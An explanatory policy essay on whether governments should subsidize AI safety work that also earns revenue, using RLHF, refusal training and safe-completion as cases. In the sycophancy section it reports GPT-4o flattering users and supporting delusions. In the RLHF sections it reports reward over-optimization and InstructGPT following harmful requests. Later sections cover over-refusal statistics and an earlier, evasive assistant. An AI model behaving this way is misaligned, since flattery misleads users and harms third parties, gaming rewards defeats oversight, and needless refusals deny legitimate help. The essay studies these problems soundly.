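# Subsidizing AI safety work that also pays commercially: relabeling, overlap, or no need for a subsidy

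## What a safety subsidy is meant to buy, and three readings of dual-purpose work

An AI safety subsidy is money a government gives companies, usually through the tax system, so that they do more work on making AI systems less harmful. Suppose the subsidy is a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on safety research, the rate proposed in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer claims the credit on $40 million it spent on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. The model runs the developer's paid chat product. After the training, it gives less help to fraudsters. It also follows instructions better, and more subscribers stay.

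Work like this is dual-purpose, meaning that it reduces harm to others and also raises the developer's revenue or product quality. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline or limit its help with harmful requests, is often dual-purpose too. Reliability work, which makes a system do what its user asked correctly and consistently, even under unusual conditions, often is as well. Whether the tax authority should give this developer its $10 million depends on what the government wants the subsidy to buy.

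### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

A company deciding how much to spend on safety weighs the cost against its private payoff, meaning the gains it keeps, such as extra sales, fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. It has no financial reason to count the external benefit, which is the reduction in harm to people who neither make nor buy the product, plus any knowledge that others can use for free.

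An externality is an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on third parties. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the concept to AI. When a powerful model makes cyberattacks cheaper, the developer and the businesses that deploy the model keep the gains, while the firms, governments and infrastructure operators under attack pay for the damage. Catastrophic risks fall even more widely, on society and future generations. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that, as a result, investment in making systems powerful is tens to hundreds of times greater than investment in making them safe. The argument depends on who bears the losses rather than on this ratio, which proves little by itself because nobody knows what the right ratio would be (safety work could simply be cheaper).

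A developer may underspend on safety even when the people at risk are its own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over an access fee, and each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, only the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest. But the bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain from its spending, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The model is theoretical and covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic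 risks.

A lab that develops a new safety method bears the full cost, but its competitors can copy the result, which adds to the shortfall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for this reason. Governments already subsidize business research for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) estimates that society's return from research is typically two to four times the firm's. It calculates that the ideal credit would be 14% at the low end of that range and 21% at the high end, compared with an effective 8.2% today. Those figures describe research in general, and the ratio for AI safety could be higher or lower.

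A corrective subsidy is public money meant to increase an activity that firms undersupply because part of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a round of misuse testing costs a developer $10 million, brings in $7 million of extra sales and spares outsiders $6 million of harm. The developer would lose $3 million on the testing, so it doesn't do it, even though society as a whole would gain $3 million. A subsidy of more than $3 million would make the testing profitable. If the testing instead brought in $12 million of extra sales, the developer would do it without a subsidy, outsiders would get the same protection, and a subsidy would only move money from the treasury to the developer.

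The subsidy also has to pay for safety work specifically, rather than support the company in general. Jensen and two co-authors (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidizing a company only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors can often be harmful.

### What a tax credit is worth

Governments can deliver the subsidy as a tax credit or a tax deduction. A credit reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar, while a deduction reduces taxable income, so its value is the amount deducted times the tax rate, as the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax credits and how do they differ from tax deductions?* explains. A $10 million credit saves a company $10 million, while a $10 million deduction saves it $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21%.

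Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which sets out the case for the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, gives the example of a fictional developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. The example takes 25% of the research spending, $10 million, and exempts that amount of income from tax. Read literally, this is a deduction that would cover about 5% of the developer's spending on qualifying research, not the advertised 25%.

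Even a true credit can be worth less than its face value. Companies can already deduct research costs, but those that claim the existing US research credit must reduce that deduction by the amount of the credit. If a safety credit followed the same rule, the developer with the $10 million credit would lose $2.1 million in other tax savings and end up $7.9 million ahead. A company with no profits has no tax bill to reduce, so the existing credit gives it nothing that year, though it can carry the credit forward. Haykel suggests making a safety credit refundable (the government pays out the unused part) or letting companies transfer or trade it.

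### Four words for where the money goes

Relabeling means claiming ordinary spending as subsidized research without changing the work, as when a developer files its customer-support salaries under "human oversight research." In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a policy that cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabeling made up 24.2% of the research those firms reported. Some of the relabeled spending was administrative, according to an earlier summary by Chen and colleagues.

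Overlap is real safety work that qualifies for the subsidy and also has a private payoff. For example, a bank might license a model partly because the model refuses to write phishing emails, which also benefits the people who would have received those emails.

Spending is additional if it happens only because of the subsidy, and inframarginal if it is subsidized but would have happened anyway. If a developer had budgeted $20 million for misuse testing and the credit leads it to spend $24 million, $4 million is additional. If the credit applies to the whole $24 million, the other $20 million is inframarginal. Spending can also rise without more work getting done. The Congressional Research Service notes that wages make up most of what companies claim under the research credit, so a firm may use it to pay the same researchers more for the same hours.

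Relabeling means claiming the subsidy for work the firm was already doing, so the subsidy pays for nothing new. Work that overlaps, serving both safety and commercial goals, may or may not have happened without the subsidy, and a claim form doesn't show which.

### Two questions that people merge

Arguments about dual-purpose work tend to conflate whether the work reduces harm to others with whether the developer would have done it without a subsidy. The answers to these two questions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

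| | The developer would do it unpaid | The developer would do it only if paid |
|---|---|---|
| **It reduces harm to others** | Training a chat model to refuse bomb-making instructions before launch, because business customers would not buy it otherwise | Hiring biologists to look for misuse routes that no customer has asked about, and publishing the test method |
| **It does not reduce harm to others** | Collecting human ratings that teach the model to lay out its answers neatly | An extra round of training on tone that is not worth its cost until a credit covers a quarter of it |

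A corrective subsidy is meant to pay for safety work that a developer would not otherwise do, such as the work of the biologists. Claiming neat layout as alignment research is the standard case of relabeling. The other two cases are harder to screen out because each passes one sensible test. An official who asks only whether the work is real safety work will fund the bomb-making refusals, which the developer would have paid for anyway. An official who asks only whether spending went up will fund the training on tone, which is additional but doesn't protect anyone.

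The cells classify spending rather than techniques, so RLHF can fall into all four, depending on what the raters were judging and how much the developer had already done. Some of the $40 million in the claim may have paid for raters who preferred friendlier answers, and some for raters who marked down help with fraud. The two questions also need different evidence. Testing the model with and without the training can help show how the training affects harm, but only budgets and the behavior of unsubsidized firms can show what the developer would have done without the subsidy.

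### Three readings of the claim

One response is that the developer is relabeling ordinary product work, and the tax authority should refuse its claim. Few people would pay for a chat product that ignores instructions or insults them, so a company that trains these faults away is finishing its product, much as a carmaker does when it tunes the steering. The work can be called "alignment", a term on Americans for Responsible Innovation's list of qualifying research, but the company does the same training with or without the credit and only changes how it labels the work in its accounts.

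Arbel (2026) argues for safety credits in *Catalytic Regulation*, but calls the difficulty of telling safety investment from general capability development the most serious objection to them. His companion article with Eyal-Cohen proposes audits to address it. He also replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. This answers a worry about diversion, but relabeling requires only a generous reading of the eligibility list, and the Chinese firms did it on a large scale. Still, ease of abuse doesn't show that this particular claim is abusive. The relabeling reading is right if the training was ordinary product work that did not change the risk to outsiders. In that case, tests of the model with and without the training would find no difference in harm to people who never use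 the product.

Someone who thinks the training reduces harm can still want the government to subsidize it even though it also makes money, treating the overlap as tolerable. The developer's profit doesn't reduce the protection outsiders receive. The existing research credit requires a commercial purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, one condition is that the research aim at knowledge useful for a new or improved product, process or similar item that the firm will sell, lease, license or use. It would be odd for a safety credit to disqualify work for the same motive. Any such program will waste some money, but it can still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues found that modest spillovers were enough to justify the Chinese tax cuts, even with about a quarter of reported research being relabeled.

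On this view it also doesn't matter much that AI developers are rich. Arbel compares a safety credit with the US tax credit for drugs against rare diseases, which went to drug companies that already had plenty of money and changed where they spent the next dollar. He points to OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, delivered 1% to 2%. That suggests a credit could change decisions, although the team was working on severe future risks and not on training a chat product. The tolerable-overlap reading is right if the credit leads to additional safety work whose benefits outweigh the cost of also paying for work developers would have done anyway. If developers would have spent every dollar they claim anyway, the credit buys none of the training's external benefit, however large that benefit is.

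The same commercial success could also mean that safety needs no subsidy. If models sell better when they are trained to behave well, competition will produce well-behaved models, and public money would only reward developers for serving their customers. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and built a brand on safety. Tsoy's model gives the idea some formal support. In it, competition among the firms that buy access to an AI model generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's joint profit. Arbel, who tells Volvo's story, also gives a counterexample from the car industry. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956, gained no competitive edge and scaled the campaign back.

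This reading is right only if developers, without a subsidy, would keep spending on safety work until another dollar brought less than a dollar of benefit to themselves and everyone else combined. The provider in Tsoy's model may stop before that point. The condition would also have to hold for each kind of safety work separately. RLHF on a chat product may pay for itself many times over, but that is little evidence that developers would fund enough research with no product attached, such as the work on severe AI risks by the "superalignment" team that OpenAI announced in 2023 and disbanded less than a year later.

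## Judging human feedback training: what it does and what it earned

The $40 million in the developer's claim paid for people to judge a chat model's answers and for the computing used to train the model with those judgments.

### How ratings change a model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it often doesn't do what the user wants. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, what a list in some computer code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which gave an explanation instead, though not quite a correct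 one.

About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers to prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.

Next came comparisons. A contractor saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

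$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs in a ranking.

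Nothing in the formula refers to harm. The reward model learns whatever the contractors' choices had in common. It will score refusals of fraud requests highly if the contractors preferred them, and the same is true of flattery.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it tries to increase is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

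$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The new model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the model from the demonstration step gave it with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that earlier model. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was incurs a penalty of $2.3\beta$. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, so with enough training the language model can learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike.

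In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how long the approximation holds. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which suggests that some of the further gain in score was an artifact of the scoring.

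### The method began as safety research

The comparison step is older than chat products. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They started from the problem that nobody knows how to write a formula for tasks like scrambling an egg. A system may score well on a rough formula without doing what its designers wanted, and the team linked this to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match people's values.

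Their solution was to show people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and ask which was better. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior the team had no obvious formula for.

This history is the main reason people classify RLHF as safety work, but it's weak evidence about a claim made today. The 2017 experiments had no customers, so a subsidy would have paid for research with little prospect of profit (although OpenAI and DeepMind funded the work without one). The developer in the example is applying a later version of that method to a product with paying subscribers. The researchers' motives in 2017 don't affect what the developer's raters were comparing, or whether it would have hired them without a subsidy.

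### What InstructGPT gained, and for whom

Ouyang and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on private payoff, because they tested their models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Some of that gap arose because GPT-3's prompts didn't show what kind of reply was wanted. When the team added a few worked examples to those prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

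Training mattered more than size. Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 people who supplied it.

Human feedback training was also cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That excludes the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues reported that data collection and computing together, including failed experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. They concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. A company that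 believes this has a good commercial reason to pay for the work without a subsidy.

The safety results are more mixed.

| What the team measured | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarizing a text | 21% of the time, down from 41% | Customers, and people who rely on what they write |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% less | Users, and people the text is about |
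| Toxic text without that request | About the same | Users, and people the text is about |
| Toxic text when the prompt asks for it | Much more | People the text is about |
| Bias on two tests of stereotypes | No improvement | Members of the stereotyped groups |

InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. This was partly because the team told contractors during training to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, because that was what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

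The InstructGPT team also tried asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. So the study measured customer satisfaction closely, but harm to outsiders only through proxies such as toxicity. On this evidence, InstructGPT's training mostly made the product better. Fewer invented facts is a real benefit, but mostly to paying customers, who can be expected to pay for it.

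### The alignment tax

People working on alignment had expected safety training to have a larger alignment tax than it did. An alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by making a system safe rather than merely useful. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. A large tax would be a good argument for a subsidy, since a developer that accepted it would lose ground to competitors that didn't. If the tax is zero or negative, there is no such loss for a subsidy to offset.

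Askell and colleagues tested only a mild intervention. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before the model's input, without retraining it on human ratings. Small models became worse at writing code, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. On a test of predicting words in a passage, accuracy fell slightly at every size. The team warned that more intensive methods might still hurt performance.

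RLHF initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning, and contractors liked the answers just as much. With this change, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one test of everyday reasoning but stayed behind on translation and some of the reading tests. Raising the penalty for drift worked less well than mixing in pretraining.

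Model size seems to explain much of the rest. Bai and colleagues found that small models performed much worse after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests with no worked examples, and about equally well on tests with a few. RLHF also improved models that already specialized in programming. The team concluded that there was "little reason to deploy" a model without such training. Since the team worked for a developer, its conclusion suggests that the training doesn't need a subsidy.

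But test scores don't measure another problem, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to someone planning a robbery is also the more harmful one. Training on both sets produced a model that was helpful in most cases and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone. Larger reward models also handled the conflict better.

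So a developer may have to give up some helpfulness to reduce harm, even if the training doesn't reduce the model's general ability. The work that protects outsiders was mainly in the harmlessness set, which the team collected separately, with different instructions. A developer that keeps separate records for each set could report what each one cost, which a single total for "RLHF" would not show.

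This work has another external benefit. Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness comparisons and said they would publish the harmlessness ones, so other developers and academics could train on them for free. A company that keeps its comparisons private does not provide this benefit.

### What has changed since

These measurements are from 2021 and 2022, on models far weaker than those on sale in 2026, and developers now do more than RLHF after pretraining. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, made an early change by using ratings from an AI system to make a model harmless, while still using human ratings to make it helpful. OpenAI's 2025 account of its methods, quoted by Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, still begins with training on ideal answers written by people. Since 2024, developers have also put much more effort into reinforcement learning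 on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers and nobody has to rate them.

A 2026 subsidy claim for "human feedback training" might therefore include few human ratings of harm. The judgments that protect outsiders may come from another model and cost very little, while most of the money goes to product quality or reasoning ability. The InstructGPT figures still help explain why companies adopted RLHF, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm an extra dollar of it prevents now.

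### Did this safety research speed up AI?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks think RLHF research did more harm than good, because it made models easier to sell and so drew money into building more powerful ones. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success.

He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate what it does and train it towards what they rate highly. He expects basic RLHF to run into trouble when people can't judge the consequences of an action, or when a system behaves well until it is too late to correct it. But many proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, use the same ingredients, and researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study where it fails. He added that RLHF research is not automatically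 good for safety and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, which is a stricter standard than checking it against a list of qualifying techniques.

He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time. He argued that training on good examples alone worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

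A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had spread because it was conversational and easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved. He thought people would have noticed sooner or later anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

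The disagreement shrank once Christiano and the critic compared definitions. The critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that more of the new money would go directly into advanced AI and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant thought the investment total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. All of these figures are rough guesses, and the estimates in weeks are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for RLHF.

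The InstructGPT results offer a check on Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version that had learned only from demonstrations 73% of the time, which is a clear advantage but doesn't show how many customers the weaker version would have lost. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. It seemed to have had no RLHF, though this was an inference from outside the company. Another participant thought poor training was to blame instead, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Bing did.

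Critics also argued that Christiano's work either added little to safety, if other companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up commercial AI, if they wouldn't have.

There is decent evidence that others would have developed this kind of training anyway. It was cheap and produced a large gain on customers' prompts, so any company selling a language model had a reason to look for something like it. Google's LaMDA chatbot, which Bai and colleagues compare with their own system, already learned from human ratings, though without reinforcement learning. On the other hand, the critic noted that before ChatGPT, the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replies that doing the work early let researchers start on the next problems early. That's reasonable, but he concedes that most of the follow-up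 research didn't work well until models were stronger than GPT-3, so the head start helped less than he had hoped.

If nobody else would have done the work for a while, then it did bring commercial AI forward, but even the critic estimates the difference in weeks. Whether losing a few weeks of preparation outweighs starting safety research earlier depends on things that neither of them measured.

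Suppose the research brought RLHF forward by $t$ months, and each month produced a benefit $s$ in safety progress and a harm $c$ from faster development of dangerous capabilities. The net effect is $t(s - c)$. If $t$ is zero, the researchers get neither credit nor blame. If $t$ is positive, the work was good when $s$ is larger than $c$ and bad when it is smaller, and $t$ only changes the size of the effect. So the dilemma doesn't show that the work was useless or harmful, but it is a valid objection to anyone who assumes a large $t$ when counting the benefits and a small one when counting the harms.

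A government deciding on a subsidy has the same problem, with the extra training that the credit leads to in place of $t$. If the credit leads to no extra training, it adds no safety. If it leads to more RLHF, it also helps pay for a more attractive product, whose revenue the developer can spend on more powerful models. An official who defends the credit's benefits by saying the work is additional can't then dismiss its side effects by saying the work would have happened anyway.

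A subsidy for ordinary training on a chat product would now probably pay for work the company would do anyway, since RLHF or something close to it has become a normal part of making such products. But a government can choose which ratings to pay for. It can pay people to try to provoke harmful answers, which raises $s$ without doing much for $c$. Ratings that reward a neat layout mostly raise the value of the product.

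### When users prefer the less safe model

So far, the private payoff and the safety benefit have at least aligned. They can conflict when it comes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily, because people often like this behavior even though it is harmful.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users, including by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a small effect on each user could add up. OpenAI began withdrawing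 the update on April 28.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was the comparison formula's weakness appearing in a live product. If approval raises the score and flattery wins approval, training produces flattery. A tax credit for training on human feedback might well have covered the work behind this update, and the accounts would have looked the same as if the work had made the model safer.

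OpenAI reversed the change within days, after a public outcry, and promised to train the model away from sycophancy. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behavior problems as it does for other safety risks. This supports the view that developers need no subsidy, because flattery that embarrasses the company is bad for business. The argument is weaker for milder flattery that users enjoy or don't notice.

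Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this milder kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

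Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the team had set up to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

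In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where participants rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change either result, nor did making the reply sound less human.

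Participants nonetheless preferred the sycophantic versions, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in the imagined conflicts and in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers may therefore have little incentive to fix the problem.

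Part of the harm falls on outsiders, which is the kind of harm a corrective subsidy is meant to address. For example, a friend who is owed an apology and doesn't get one may never have used the chatbot. Training a model to disagree with users when they are in the wrong would help that friend, but the developer would give up some of the ratings that keep customers coming back. Such training is therefore a better candidate for public money than training a chat model to follow instructions, even though people compare pairs of answers in both.

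The evidence has limits. The team measured quality ratings and what people said they intended to do after one conversation, not revenue. The imagined conflicts were ones where the forum and GPT-4o had disagreed, so those effects are probably larger than they would be in typical use. Users might also tire of flattery over months, which would give developers a commercial reason to reduce it. And some of this training would happen without a subsidy, since OpenAI has already committed itself to work on sycophancy.

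*Science* published the 2026 study and later a response to it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which treats the findings as establishing a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. The experiments support only the second half of that link, because they randomly varied the replies people saw but not how the models were trained. They can show that sycophantic replies changed people's judgments and intentions, but not how much of the sycophancy in commercial models comes from RLHF or how much it would cost a developer to train it away.

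## Judging refusal training and misuse safeguards

Users notice refusals at once, but they don't complain about flattery they enjoy. Some of the users a model refuses are paying customers, and how much refusing them costs the developer depends on what the model refuses and how often it refuses harmless requests.

### How developers get a model to refuse

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is to train it to imitate examples that pair harmful requests with the answers it should give. Writing those answers by hand takes time, so *Constitutional AI* had a model write its own. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behavior. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify what was harmful about that answer and then rewrite it.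 The new version called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated this with instructions drawn at random from a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and trained another model on the final rewrites.

The next stage rewarded the model for following the written rules. The model gave two answers to each harmful request, and an AI system picked the one that better fitted a principle from the list. Those choices trained a reward model, as human rankings do in RLHF. The method needed only about ten principles and no human ratings of harm, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human ratings.

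The researchers also wanted a better product. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. The new assistant explained its objections instead. Crowdworkers preferred it to the versions trained on human ratings of harm, but the researchers had told them to favor the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

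Developers also put safeguards around the model. One is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, or relax it for selected customers.

### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company changed this. Its o3 model fully answered one question about pyrotechnics and refused another that asked for the same information but sounded more suspicious. The training had focused on the user's apparent intent rather than on the danger of the answer.

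The new method, safe-completion, scores the answer. During reinforcement learning, one reward model rates how well the answer keeps to OpenAI's content policy, and another rates how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's revised policy allows, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would push the model towards the overview. When the model must decline a request, it can still earn a helpfulness score by explaining why or suggesting a safe alternative.

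This makes a subsidy claim harder to divide between safety and helpfulness. Bai and colleagues used a separate set of comparisons for each, but a single safe-completion run improves both, and the accounts don't list their costs separately.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a test model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training but differed from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

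| Model | Answers rated safe | How often reviewers found it more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, with safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, users gained much more than outsiders did. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion version of the test model was about as safe as the other version and scored roughly half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Automated graders found that it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behavior, though the team thinks these were less serious. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but that difference reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models.

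OpenAI had a good commercial reason to make this change and did so without a safety credit. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes a growing body of similar research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Who gains from a refusal

A retailer that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to produce slurs or sexual content, so it will look for a model that refuses such requests. These refusals protect the brands of the developer and its business customers. But customers get annoyed when the model refuses harmless requests. Since the people who pay for the product bear most of the consequences when a model refuses too little or too much, the developer has a commercial reason to get the balance about right.

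Refusing help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks mainly protects people who have no dealings with the developer, but much of the burden falls on paying users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of why it's hard to block only the dangerous work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A filter broad enough to stop someone making a weapon would probably stop some of these scientists too. A developer that considers only its own revenue will therefore tend to refuse too little.

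Some safeguards protect outsiders and also benefit the developer. Refusing to write phishing emails protects the people who would receive them, but it can also help persuade a bank to buy the model. A developer would also suffer badly if its model helped with a biological attack, so it has some private incentive to prevent one. But its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, and the harm to others could be far greater.

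### What wrongful refusals and classifiers cost

Over-refusal means refusing requests that are harmless but sound sensitive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models measures both over-refusal and the handling of harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs tests with no standing instructions through the API, which businesses use to build a model into their own software. It also runs tests on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds instructions to every conversation.

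| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Harmful requests handled safely: claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

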